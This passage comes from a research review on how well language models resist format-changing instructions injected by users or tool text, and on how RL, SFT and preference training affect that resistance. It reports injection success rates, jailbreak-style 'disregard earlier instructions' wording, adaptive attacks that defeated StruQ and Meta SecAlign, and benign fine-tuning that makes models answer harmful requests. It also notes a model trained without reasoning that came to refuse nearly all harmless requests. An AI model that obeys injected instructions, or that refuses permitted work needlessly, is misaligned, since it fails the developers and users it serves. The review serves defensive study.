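The injected instructions about format fell into six families of 96 scenarios each: changing the language, adding an emoji, adding a disclaimer, writing in capitals, replacing spaces with underscores, and using a JSON code block. Models resisted them only 49.8% of the time on average, and no family averaged above 57.0%. This is direct evidence that text from a tool can control the form of a model's answer.

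The table compares how often selected models kept to their format rules against users and how often they resisted format changes injected through tools.

| Model | Conflict from the user | Conflict from a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.7% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 97.9% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.4, low reasoning | 97.7% | 74.1% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 92.8% | 43.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 98.9% | 87.0% |
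| Gemma 4 31B, without reasoning | 94.5% | 49.2% |
| GLM 5 | 82.3% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 77.6% | 11.1% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 62.0% | 1.1% |
| Average of 32 configurations | 84.5% | 49.8% |

GPT-5.4 resisted injected format changes about twice as often with medium reasoning as with none. Gemma 4 31B, tested with the same weights both times, scored nearly 38 points higher with reasoning than without. Developers who turn reasoning off to save time or money may lose much of this protection, at least with these two models.

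Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 followed none of the injected instructions in any category, so the weakness is not inevitable. In a wider check of 10,000 successful answers from all the models, a judge rated 79.0% as fully completing the user's task and another 16.8% as substantially completing it, which suggests that the two Claude models did not resist the instructions simply by refusing to work.

Models often resisted injected actions much better than injected formats. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 resisted 98.3% of attempts to trigger unauthorized actions, such as closing other customers' support tickets, but only 43.3% of format changes. This may be because developers train models to recognize dangerous actions, while a request to answer in capitals looks harmless. An agent with a low attack success rate on hijacking tests may therefore still abandon its output format.

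Compliance with the rules also depended on how the injected text was presented. Across all types of rule, it fell from 75.4% when the text contained only the instruction to 64.0% in the most elaborate version, which also told the model to drop its original task. Some models showed the opposite pattern. Grok 4.20 with reasoning resisted the elaborate version more often, perhaps because it was easier to recognize as an attack.

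In these scenarios, unlike the support desk, the injected instruction adds a format where the user had not specified one, so the model does not have to abandon an explicit demand for JSON. A model that already has a format instruction might resist better. Testing this would take a system message that requires JSON and a retrieved document containing an instruction to write prose.

### Whether the system message has any authority

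A model may keep its format because the rule is in the system message or because it tends to produce that format anyway. Suppose a model always writes prose when one instruction asks for prose and another asks for JSON. It will seem to always follow the system message when that message asks for prose and never follow it when it asks for JSON, even though the system message has no influence in either case.

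Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, designed a test that separates the two explanations. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, two of which involve JSON, and tested eight models under four conditions:

1. The system message contains one instruction, and the user only gives the task.
2. The user gives the instruction and the task, with no system message.
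3. The system message and the user give opposing instructions.
4. The user's message contains both opposing instructions.

The first two conditions test whether the model can follow each instruction at all. Every model scored at least 94% on both, so inability does not explain the failures under conflict. The researchers ran each conflict in both directions, with the system message requiring JSON in one and the user requiring it in the other, so that a preference for either format would not distort the average.

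The fourth condition measures what happens when neither instruction has a higher rank. Suppose a model follows the first of two opposing instructions 40% of the time when both are in the user's message. If it follows that instruction 60% of the time once the instruction is moved to the system message, the move has added 20 percentage points. If the rate falls to 15% instead, the move has made the model less likely to follow the instruction. Balp-Straffon and colleagues call the difference between the two rates the System Authority Delta.

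The eight models fell into three groups:

| Group | Model | System Authority Delta |
|---|---|---|
| System message adds authority | Gemma-4-31B | +0.45 |
| | gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 |
| | Gemma-4-E4B | +0.19 |
| Little or no effect | Gemma-3-27B | +0.02 |
| | Gemma-4-E2B | −0.03 |
| System message reduces compliance | Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | −0.26 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.29 |

A possible explanation for Gemma-3-27B's behavior is that its chat template has no separate system role. The template puts the system message's text into the user's turn, so the model may be unable to distinguish the developer's instructions from the user's. A developer can still write a system message, but it has no special status.

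Balp-Straffon and colleagues also varied the wording of the system and user messages. One version of the user message told the model, in jailbreak-style language, to disregard its earlier instructions. This reduced the two Llama models' compliance with the system message to 2% or less. Gemma-4-31B still usually followed the system message, and neither gpt-oss-20b nor Gemma-4-E4B showed a comparable drop. The other three models had intermediate results.

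Jailbreak-style wording eliminated Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with the system message, but that compliance was already low. Across all wordings, the model followed the system message in only 10% of conflicts. Stronger wording in the system message barely helped this model, but it raised gpt-oss-20b's compliance by 27 points. The benefit of a strongly worded format instruction therefore depends on whether the model already prioritizes the system message.

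Even a model that follows the system message when instructions conflict can produce output that software cannot read. Gemma-3-27B included comments on the conflict in 34.3% of its answers, compared with 0.3% for gpt-oss-20b.

The researchers then examined Llama-3.1-8B's internal activations to see whether it had simply failed to detect the conflict. A linear classifier using the activations from just before the model answered predicted which instruction the model would follow with 97% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two outcomes). A classifier given only the conflict, its direction and the wording reached 80%. The activations therefore contained information about the outcome that the prompt's category did not provide.

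On four of the conflicts, adding a fixed vector to the activations while the model wrote raised the share of coherent answers that followed the system message from 13.2% to 53.0%. When the system message asked for plain text and the user asked for JSON, the altered model obeyed the system message in 85% of its coherent answers. When the system message asked for JSON and the user asked for plain text, which is the case that matters to developers of structured output, the vector had almost no effect. This result comes from a single small model, but it fits the idea that a habit of writing prose can make it harder to keep a model writing JSON when a user asks for something else.

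### Format rules among many other rules

A format instruction is rarely the only rule in a system message. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied prompts that people had written for assistants on two public platforms and found an average of 5.1 guardrails per prompt. They define a guardrail as any rule with a clear pass or fail, which includes many format rules. In one prompt, the model plays a duck in Baltimore's harbour and may answer only with quacks and descriptions of its movements. A user who orders the duck to speak English is attempting a format override.

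Models can fail to keep their output format even when no instructions conflict. Mu and colleagues took the system prompt of a text-adventure game and added between one and 20 rules, each requiring specific text in a particular situation. The pass rates of all five models fell towards zero as the number of rules grew, although no user message was hostile. When a format instruction is one of 20 rules, some failures that look like successful attacks may therefore be ordinary mistakes.

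In another test, researchers moved the formatting rules in requests from the user's message to the system message. Models that followed the rules well in one place did not always do so in the other. A developer who tests a JSON instruction by typing it into a chat window may therefore misjudge how well it will work in a system message.

The researchers also tried to strengthen the system prompt's effect without retraining the model. They used classifier-free guidance, which computes the model's token probabilities with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference. Suppose an opening brace and "Here" are the only plausible first tokens. Without the system prompt, the log-odds of the brace are −2, a probability of 12%. With it, they are 0, or 50%. A guidance strength of 1.5 multiplies this increase of 2 by 1.5, so the log-odds rise by 3 to +1, and the brace's probability becomes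 73%.

This method improved Llama 3.1 8B on several benchmarks, but it gave little or no further benefit to a version that Mu and colleagues had already trained to follow system prompts, first on supervised examples and then on preference pairs. It makes a format more likely but does not guarantee it. It would also amplify the system prompt's existing influence, so it can do little for a model that the prompt barely affects.

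### What constrained decoding prevents

All of these tests imposed formats through instructions. Correctly implemented constrained decoding prevents a model from switching to plain prose, however strongly worded the hostile message is.

But many format changes do not violate a schema. The table shows some of the benchmarks' format changes applied to the support desk, whose summary field accepts any text.

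| What the hostile message requests | With a format instruction | With correct constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prose instead of JSON | Possible | Impossible |
| JSON inside a code block | Possible | Impossible |
| Another language | Possible | Possible in the summary |
| Capital letters throughout | Possible | Possible in the summary |
| An added disclaimer | Possible | Possible in the summary |
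| The wrong category | Possible | Possible |

Five of the six format changes injected in IH-Benchmark could take effect inside the free-text summary, and all six conflicts in Control Illusion could also arise there. Constrained decoding protects only the structure the schema describes, so a developer who needs the summary in English must check its language separately or replace the free text with fixed options.

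An attacker who understands the system would often rather make the model choose the wrong category than break its output format, because a prose response will probably trigger an error while a wrong category passes validation.

A limit on output length can still cut the output off partway and leave it invalid, and a hostile message can exploit this by getting the model to write a very long summary. The software should therefore check why generation stopped.

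Refusals are the other exception, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't require them to follow the schema. If a program treats every missing object as a temporary fault and retries, one dangerous request in a support message could cause repeated failures. A program that recognizes the refusal signal can send the message to a person instead.

These exceptions require different fixes, so a security test should report their rates separately. A prose answer from a supposedly constrained system suggests a fault in the decoder or its settings, a fragment suggests that the output hit the length limit, and a wrong category suggests an error in the model's judgement.

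### What would settle the matter for fine-tuned formats

The benchmarks mostly test general chat models, which have to change format whenever a legitimate user asks. A model fine-tuned instead to produce one kind of JSON object might resist a request for prose because it has produced JSON in thousands of training examples. Or it might treat the request as an ordinary instruction, since its training data never included one that it should ignore. Hu and Wu claim that reinforcement learning (RL) makes models harder to override, but they give no counts that could show which of these happens.

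A useful experiment would be to train several versions of one base model on the same task and schema, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference training and RL. The base model, given only a format instruction, would serve as a comparison. Each version would receive the same customer messages in four forms: unchanged, with a polite request for prose, with a hostile demand for prose, and with the same demand hidden in a retrieved document.

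The unchanged messages provide each version's baseline. Suppose the SFT model breaks the format on 5% of ordinary messages and 50% of hostile ones, while the RL model breaks it on 0.5% and 20%. The RL model is safer to deploy because it fails less often under attack. But the hostile wording multiplies its odds of failure by about 50, compared with 19 for the SFT model. In this invented example, the RL model is more sensitive to the attack, and its advantage comes from failing less often on ordinary messages.

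The experiment should also include runs in which the prompt doesn't mention the format. Fine-tuned models can often produce their format without being told, which saves tokens, but then a hostile request for prose is the only format instruction in the prompt. If resistance disappears in these runs, it depended on the system message as well as the training. If it remains, the researchers should check whether the model can still write prose when the system message asks for it. A model that can't would resist every request for prose, even if it hadn't learned whose instructions to follow.

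Such a test would need about 290 independent hostile messages per model to distinguish a failure rate of 20% from one of 30%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Distinguishing 1% from 2% would take about 2,300. The messages would have to vary in content and wording, because 290 copies of one demand would show only how the models respond to that demand.

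## Does reinforcement learning resist overriding instructions better than supervised training?

The experiments published by October 2026 do not show that reinforcement learning (RL) by itself makes a model harder to override. In the closest comparison, a model trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same conflicting instructions resisted them about as well as one trained with RL, although RL did less damage to the model's other abilities. There is better evidence for including conflicting instructions in the training data, which has helped in both RL and preference training.

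### Three changes that often come together

A developer who wants the support-desk model to keep to JSON can change three things about its training. The first is the method, which may be SFT, preference training or RL. The second is whether training scores bad outputs, such as a paragraph of prose, or only shows the model good ones. The third is whether any of the training messages ask for something the system message forbids.

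Many experiments change two or three of these at once. If a developer replaces SFT on ordinary messages with RL on hostile ones and the model then resists attacks better, the improvement could come from any of the changes. Hu and Wu's comparison of RL-Struct with SFT changed both the method and the scoring, and they don't describe training either model on hostile messages.

Most of the training data described below consists of conflicting messages, which request something that would break a higher-ranked rule, perhaps politely. Hostile messages, which are written to defeat the rule, are less common.

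### Training against an attacker

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, to follow the instruction hierarchy. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model writes a task skeleton, which consists of a high-priority instruction, an empty slot for a lower-priority message and a short Python program that grades any answer. The instruction can be as simple as a demand for valid JSON.
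2. Automatic tests run the program on answers that should pass and answers that should fail. A person then reviews the tasks that survive.
3. During training, a second model fills the slot. This attacker proposes a message, learns whether it made the current version of GPT-5-Mini break the rule, and revises it until it stops or runs out of attempts.
4. GPT-5-Mini answers the final message several times, the program scores the answers, and RL makes the better ones more likely.

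The tasks are deliberately easy so that failures result from the conflicting instructions, not from the difficulty of the task. A program grades the responses because a model can learn to fool a language-model judge. The attacker's weights never change, but its messages become harder to resist because it tests them on the model being trained, which keeps improving.

The attacker also provides failures for RL to train on, which become rare on ordinary messages as the model improves. If the model fails 30% of the time on the attacker's messages, 88% of groups of six answers contain both successes and failures. The model learns little from an attack that works 99% of the time, because only 6% of the groups then contain a good answer.

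The table compares the model before and after training.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average resistance on 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Conversations in which the user contradicts the system message | 84% | 95% |
| Rules in the system message with no conflict | 92% | 96% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt-injection test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public security benchmark | 88% | 91% |
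| Tasks that human attackers broke | 36.2% | 11.7% |

The strongest evidence comes from the human attackers, because they could adapt their messages to the model they were attacking. Guo and colleagues hired 127 people and offered a bounty, usually $510, for each combination of model and task type, to be split among those who broke it. The attackers averaged 52 attempts per task against the trained model and 33 against the original, but they succeeded less often against the trained model. Its resistance was not complete, though. When Guo and colleagues used RL to train a new attacker against the finished model, the attacker's success rate started low and kept climbing.

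A model can score well on such tests by refusing everything, so the training set includes harmless requests that an attacker has reworded to look forbidden. Refusing one of these counts as a failure. When the model was trained without these requests, average resistance was slightly higher (95.7% instead of 94.1%), but the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. Even with these requests included, training lowered the model's win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, from 71% to 66% in ordinary chat.

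These results show that RL against an attacker works, but not that RL was necessary. The main experiments compare the trained model only with the original GPT-5-Mini. They include no SFT model trained on the same messages and no RL model trained without an attacker, so the effects of the training method, scoring and prompts can't be separated.

Valid JSON is also only one of 19 types of rule, and the main results do not report it separately. To reduce noise, Guo and colleagues made their graders treat plain JSON and JSON inside a code block alike. That is sensible for teaching a model which instructions to prioritize, but the training therefore does not discourage the code-block markers that caused most of the failures in Verma's study.

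### The same conflicts with and without reinforcement learning

Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts. They started from a public set of tasks that pair a user request with a system-message rule that a program can check, such as writing only in lowercase. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote half of the user messages to subtly contradict the rule. In one example, the system message requires at least eight highlighted sections, but in the rewritten message the user asks for a meal plan without special formatting.

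The rewriting left the system message's rule unchanged, so the original checking program could still grade the answers. The resulting dataset, VerIH, has 7,192 prompts and is somewhat noisy, since Claude judged that only 87.5% of a sample of 500 rewritten prompts contained a conflict.

During training, a line in the system message tells the model to think about how the two messages relate and give the system message precedence. The model writes its reasoning, then its answer. The program scores the answer, so RL rewards reasoning only when it leads to an answer that follows the rule. In tests where the two messages conflicted, the share of Qwen3-8B's reasoning that explicitly compared them rose from 68.1% to 91.5%.

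Reasoning mattered for RL as well. When Zheng and colleagues trained and tested Qwen3-14B without reasoning, RL taught it to refuse nearly everything. Jailbreak prompts succeeded only 0.15% of the time, but the model answered only 12.8% of harmless requests.

For the supervised models, gpt-oss-120b, a larger OpenAI model, generated reasoning and answers for the same prompts. The resulting examples formed two sets of 60,000, one with only correct answers and one that also included wrong ones. Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on each set by updating all its weights. They also trained a version on the unfiltered set with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones.

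The table gives the main results. IHEval's conflict score measures how well the model follows the higher-ranked instruction. HarmBench and WildJailbreak contain harmful requests, and TensorTrust contains players' attempts to get past a password check. All models received the instruction about priorities, plus general safety rules for the three attack benchmarks.

| Measure | Before training | SFT, all weights, correct answers only | SFT with LoRA | RL |
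|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHEval conflict score (higher is better) | 46.5% | 65.3% | 66.4% | 63.5% |
| HarmBench attack success | 2.8% | 9.1% | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| WildJailbreak attack success | 64.1% | 46.2% | 19.6% | 41.3% |
| TensorTrust attack success | 49.1% | 51.1% | 31.2% | 32.6% |
| TensorTrust legitimate requests answered correctly | 86.8% | 82.6% | 80.9% | 86.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 80.9% | 67.9% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
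| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 93.4% | 75.8% | 85.8% | 94.2% |

Zheng and colleagues write that RL outperforms all the baselines. It does on knowledge and mathematics, but the LoRA model did better than the RL model on three of the four measures of conflict and attack. Two of those leads are small. For comparison, Chaudhry found that scores on counting problems moved by up to 2.3 percentage points when the same trained model ran on a different machine. The lead on WildJailbreak is too large to dismiss as that kind of variation. Needless refusals do not explain it either, because the LoRA model still answered 96.0% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, compared with 97.6% for the RL model.

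The comparison is not fully matched. The supervised models learned from a larger model, which may have passed on its own tendencies in which instructions to follow. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of the teacher, gives the system message real authority. RL was limited to what Qwen3-8B could already produce. RL also updated all the weights, but it did better on all three attack benchmarks than the supervised model in the table that was trained that way too. Still, SFT raised the conflict score by nearly 20 points without penalizing bad answers, so a large gain requires neither RL nor a penalty.

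RL's advantage in general ability also matters to developers, because a support-desk model that resists attacks but misreads more customer messages may not be an improvement. One likely reason RL preserves more of this ability is that it trains on the model's own writing, which changes the model less than training it to imitate another model. If so, SFT on the model's own best answers might avoid much of the loss, but Zheng and colleagues did not test that.

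### When the method stays the same and the prompts change

Zheng and colleagues also ran RL on the same number of examples using only ordinary prompts without conflicts. This isolates the effect of the training prompts because the method and scoring stay the same. The table gives the IHEval conflict scores for the four models they tested this way.

| Model | Before training | RL on ordinary prompts | RL with half the prompts conflicting |
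|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.3% | 42.4% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5% | 54.0% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 47.8% | 53.0% | 66.0% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 20.0% | 22.1% | 38.3% |

RL on ordinary prompts raised the scores by 2 to 8 points, which gives some support to Hu and Wu's idea that a model trained on its everyday mistakes also becomes harder to override. But in every model, replacing half of those prompts with conflicting ones raised the scores more than ordinary RL had, adding another 9 to 16 points. No SFT model was trained on ordinary prompts alone, so the gain from ordinary RL may not be specific to RL either.

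The full training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 40.6% to 84.5% on the part of IHEval closest to a format override, in which multi-turn conversations contradict the system message's formatting rules. On conflicts that arrive through tools, the score rose only from 33.3% to 38.7%. VerIH contains no tool messages, so a model trained on it to resist overrides from customers may not also resist instructions in retrieved documents.

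The gain was also much smaller in a newer and larger model. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, adding the line about priorities to the system message raised the IHEval conflict score from 71.1% to 91.0%, and RL raised it only to 92.5%.

### A case where reinforcement learning leads

Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) obtained a result more favourable to RL in *HIPO*. They took 2,000 pairs of system and user messages, half of them conflicting, and kept 200 for testing. They used the same dataset to train five small models with SFT on example answers, direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of answers, and their own form of RL.

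Their method, HIPO, gives each answer two scores from a language-model judge, one for obeying the system message and one for helping the user. It maximizes helpfulness on the condition that average obedience reaches 0.7. To enforce the condition, training ranks the answers to each prompt on both scores and combines the two results as

A = A_user + λ × A_sys,

where A_user and A_sys measure how far an answer is above or below its group's average. The weight λ rises while average obedience is below 0.7 and falls once it is above. Suppose λ is 2 and an answer pleases the user by ignoring the required format, with A_user = +1 and A_sys = −0.8. Its total is −0.6, so training makes it less likely. If λ had fallen to 0.5, the total would be +0.6 and training would encourage the same answer.

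On the conflicting test prompts, average obedience across the five models was 0.60 before training, 0.62 after SFT, 0.63 after DPO and 0.70 after HIPO. HIPO's answers were also the most helpful of the four, averaging 0.59 compared with 0.40 for SFT. When Chen, Luo and colleagues rewarded only obedience, Llama-3.2-3B's obedience reached 0.85, but its helpfulness fell to 0.21.

The prompts were the same for every method, so this is evidence for RL. But the judge that scored the test also supplied HIPO's reward, so HIPO trained directly on the test's measure while SFT and DPO did not. Chen, Luo and colleagues report that other judges gave consistent results, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. HIPO's score of 0.70 is also exactly the target they set.

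Differences in the supervised data probably also help explain why this result differs from Zheng and colleagues'. SFT had at most 1,800 training prompts in this study, compared with 60,000 answers from a strong teacher in theirs. The strength of an SFT baseline therefore depends on its training data, and weak example answers can make RL look better than it is.

Attack success rates also complicate the comparison because they don't show how often a model refuses harmless requests. Chen, Luo and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B a safety instruction and tested it on three sets of harmful requests. SFT matched or slightly outperformed HIPO on two of them, but it refused 28.1% of harmless requests, while HIPO refused 8.6%.

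### Preference training on conflicting instructions

A developer can also penalize bad answers without RL. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) did this by using DPO on conflicts between two goals. They divide every task into a goal, which is what to do, and constraints, which limit how to do it. A customer who asks the support desk for prose instead of JSON contradicts a constraint, while one who asks for a translation instead of a classification replaces the goal. According to their analysis, existing training sets, including IH-Challenge, lack conflicts between two goals.

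They wrote 99 simple text-processing instructions, each with a Python program that carries it out. They then put one instruction in the system message and another in the user message, each telling the model to process the message that contains the other. For example, the system message says to put the user's message inside XML tags, and the user says to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The preferred answer is the user's message, unchanged, inside the tags, and the rejected answer is the system message with its case swapped. Programs produce both answers, so no judge has to decide which is right.

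The 99 instructions form 9,702 ordered pairs. Removing pairs with an empty answer or two identical answers left 9,544. Each pair also appears with the instructions swapped, so an instruction that takes priority in one example is overridden in another. A model therefore can't do well by always preferring one kind of output and has to identify which message has the higher rank. Fine-tuning on a single JSON schema lacks this safeguard, because "always write this object" fits every training example.

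Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues calculate a model's resistance rate by dividing its score on tasks with conflicting instructions by its score on the same tasks without the conflict. A model that scores 60 with conflicts and 80 without them has a resistance rate of 75%. Training raised the average rate across four benchmarks, including IHEval and IH-Benchmark, by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points for Gemma4-12B-it. Average performance without conflicts changed by less than 2 points.

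These are large gains from artificial exercises, and they carried over to tool results and to languages other than English. The study did not test attacks that adapt to the trained model. It also did not compare the method with SFT or RL, although an SFT version would have been easy to make by training on the preferred answers alone.

A second experiment added the new pairs to 6,306 existing ones, which raised the resistance rate by 18.0 and 10.5 points over training on the existing pairs alone. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues attribute the gain to the new type of conflict. But the combined set had 15,850 pairs, so the model received 248 training updates instead of 99, and some of the gain may come from having more data.

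### Whether scoring bad outputs helps

In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned several small models on ordinary chat data, then replaced it with an equal amount of data that included realistic system messages and users who contradicted them. This modestly improved results across their benchmarks. Adding DPO, with rejected answers from a weaker model that often ignored its system message, led to large improvements on some benchmarks.

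Mu and colleagues conclude that negative examples are very effective for this kind of rule, perhaps because an answer either follows the rule or does not. They predict that full RL would probably do better still, but they did not test it. Their DPO models had extra data and training as well as negative examples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the negative examples.

The order was different on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with injected instructions, where SFT achieved most of the reduction in successful injections. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the share of injections that succeeded fell from 4.24% to 0.91% with SFT on the improved supervised data, and then to zero with DPO. The share of user tasks that the agent completed under attack rose from 24.9% to 31.8% with SFT, then fell to 28.2% with DPO.

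Two defences against prompt injection, *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) and *SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024), offer another comparison of supervised with preference training. Both structure the model's input but leave its output format unrestricted. Special markers separate the developer's instruction from untrusted data, and software removes any such markers from the data so that an attacker cannot forge them.

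StruQ uses supervised fine-tuning on data in which some inputs contain an injected instruction and the example answer ignores it. SecAlign trains on the same kind of input, but pairs a preferred answer that follows the developer with a rejected answer that follows the injection. SecAlign reported lower attack success rates than StruQ. Since both methods train on injected instructions, this suggests that the rejected answers help. *Meta SecAlign* (2025) later applied preference training to larger models. But *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reported that attacks designed to adapt to a defence got past both StruQ and Meta SecAlign.

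### What the comparisons isolate

The table shows which of the three changes each comparison makes.

| Comparison | Training method | Scoring of bad outputs | Conflicting prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and Wu, RL against SFT | Changes | Changes | None described |
| Guo and colleagues, before and after RL | Changes | Changes | Change |
| Zheng and colleagues, RL against SFT | Changes | Changes | Same |
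| Zheng and colleagues, RL with and without conflicts | Same | Same | Change |
| Chen, Luo and colleagues, RL against SFT | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Chen, Luo and colleagues, RL against DPO | Changes | Same | Same |
| StruQ against SecAlign | Changes | Changes | Similar |

The best evidence is about the training prompts. In the one table row where only the prompts change, conflicting prompts improved all four models more than RL on ordinary prompts had. Preference training on conflicting prompts also produced large gains without RL. A developer choosing between switching to RL and adding conflicting prompts to the training data should therefore try adding the prompts first.

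The case for scoring bad outputs is weaker but reasonable. Training on rejected answers helped in both Mu and colleagues' study and SecAlign. In the HIPO study, however, DPO was barely better than SFT, and in Zheng and colleagues' study SFT did about as well as RL without penalizing any outputs. The benefit may depend on whether the rejected answers follow the wrong person's instructions or merely contain syntax errors.

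The evidence on RL is mixed. HIPO beat DPO with the same prompts, but HIPO had been trained directly on the measure used to compare them. Zheng and colleagues found that RL preserved other skills better but had no clear advantage in resisting conflicting instructions. RL may still have an advantage, since Chaudhry found one on counting problems under much better controlled conditions. Nobody appears to have run a similarly well-controlled comparison on instructions to abandon a format.

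### What a matched test needs

A matched test would train one base model in four ways: SFT on ordinary messages, SFT with half the messages hostile, RL on ordinary messages, and RL with half the messages hostile. All four versions would use the same schema and the same total number of messages. Zheng and colleagues ran close equivalents of all but SFT on ordinary messages.

The supervised answers should come from the model being trained, as they did in Chaudhry's experiment, so that supervised training doesn't have the advantage of a stronger teacher. For JSON, the supervised versions would learn from the sampled objects that pass validation, while RL would score every sample. However, if a hostile message makes the model fail every time, the supervised versions would have no valid answer to learn from. In Chaudhry's mixed set, 5 of the 100 prompts had no correct answer among 192 attempts.

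Researchers must also choose whether to match the two methods' budgets by sampled answers or by training tokens, and they should report both. Chaudhry gave both methods 19,200 sampled answers on two of the three prompt sets, but SFT trained on its correct answers several times. On the easy prompts, SFT trained on 47.2 million tokens and RL on 12.4 million. Chaudhry also used 27 trial runs to tune the supervised method, trained each version three times, and registered the predictions in advance. These steps make it less likely that a lead for RL comes from a poorly tuned baseline or a lucky run.

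The hostile messages used in training should also be comparable across versions. In IH-Challenge, the attacker tailors its messages to the model being trained. If only the RL version had such an attacker, it would train on attacks aimed at its own weaknesses, while the SFT version would train on attacks that weren't tailored to it. Either all versions should train on one fixed set of messages, or each should have its own attacker with the same number of attempts. With separate attackers, SFT would have to proceed in rounds, with new attacks and new answers each time.

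The test could separate the effect of penalties from that of RL by adding preference training on pairs made from the same sampled answers. Each pair would prefer a valid object to a malformed one or to prose. If this version matched RL, the benefit would come from penalizing bad answers, not from RL's continual sampling.

The final attacks should use wording and tactics that no version saw in training, and some should arrive through a channel not used in training, such as a retrieved document. Each version should also face new attackers who can adapt to it, with the same number of attempts against each version. A strict parser should score the outputs. The test should also include system messages that permit prose, to check that the model has learned whose instructions to follow and can still write something other than JSON.

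Suppose the four versions break their format at these rates on unseen attacks:

| Training method | Ordinary messages only | Half the messages hostile |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 50% | 12% |
| RL | 35% | 10% |

In this invented result, training on hostile messages lowers the failure rate by 38 points for SFT and 25 points for RL. Switching from SFT to RL lowers it by 15 points without hostile messages but only 2 points with them, from 12% to 10%. Confirming a difference that small would take about 3,800 independent attacks per version. A developer who already trains on hostile messages would therefore have little reason to switch. If RL with hostile messages failed 2% of the time instead of 10%, it would be making much better use of the same messages, and the case for switching would be strong.

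## Does fine-tuning for a task or format make a model easier to jailbreak?

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model answer harmful requests that it used to refuse. The share of test requests affected has ranged from almost none to most, depending on the data, the prompt template and the amount of training. In one experiment, training on JSON answers reduced refusals more than training on the same answers in prose. The model can still follow its format perfectly, so a developer who only checks whether the output parses won't notice the change.

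### Early evidence on lists

The first signs that format matters came from older models. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 random examples from Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. They measured the attack success rate (ASR) as the share of answers to 520 harmful requests that got the highest harm score from the judge, GPT-3.5. The ASR was 0% before fine-tuning and 13.0% after. When they rewrote the same 100 answers as lists and fine-tuned the original model on those instead, the ASR was 55.5%. The 13.0% and 55.5% figures are averages over five runs, and the gap between them is much larger than the variation between runs.

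Training on 100 harmless calculation and unit-conversion questions from Alpaca had the same effect, giving an ASR of 56.3%, slightly more than the rewritten lists. He et al. offer two tentative explanations. The first is that training on lists or mathematics changes the model's weights in a slightly similar direction to training on openly harmful examples, whereas training on random examples does not. The second is that a model that learns to begin its answers with "1." may become less likely to begin with an apology, and safety training acts mainly on those first few tokens. An opening brace could displace the apology in the same way, but the study did not include JSON.

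Fine-tuning seems to weaken refusals less in newer models. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, fine-tuned three of them on the 100 Alpaca examples that He and colleagues' method had selected as most damaging. A language model then scored answers to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help). On the same 520 requests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 1.59 after this training, compared with 1.13 after training on ordinary Alpaca data. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's averages barely differed, at 1.04 and 1.00. In the 2024 study, training on examples selected in a similar way had led Llama 2 to answer about 70% of the requests.

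### Prompt templates

The damage also depends on the prompt template, the fixed text that software puts around each user's message. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics problems using one template at a time, then tested each model with all the templates. The table gives the ASR for three of the templates on 400 direct harmful requests, as judged by GPT-4. The safety prompt is a system message with instructions to be helpful but safe.

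| Training template | Tested with plain chat | Tested with Alpaca wording | Tested with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.75% | 4.75% | 0.00% |
| Plain chat | 11.00% | 20.50% | 1.08% |
| Alpaca wording | 8.08% | 46.42% | 1.00% |
| Safety prompt | 6.83% | 18.92% | 18.08% |

In each column, the model fine-tuned with the template used in the test has the highest ASR. The most surprising result is in the last column, where the model fine-tuned with the safety prompt was far less safe under that prompt than models that had never seen it in fine-tuning. Every training example paired the safety prompt with a helpful answer to a mathematics problem, so the model probably learned to answer whenever the prompt was present.

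Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one at deployment. With plain chat in training and the safety prompt in testing, the model solved 30.0% of the mathematics problems, compared with 33.5% with the safety prompt in both. This drop in accuracy is modest relative to the reduction in ASR from 18.08% to 1.08%.

The remedy worked less well against a jailbreak that adds computer-optimized text to the request. Training with plain chat raised this attack's success rate from 4.0% to 36.7% under the same template. Adding the safety prompt at test time lowered it to 15.0%, compared with 2.0% for the original model with that prompt.

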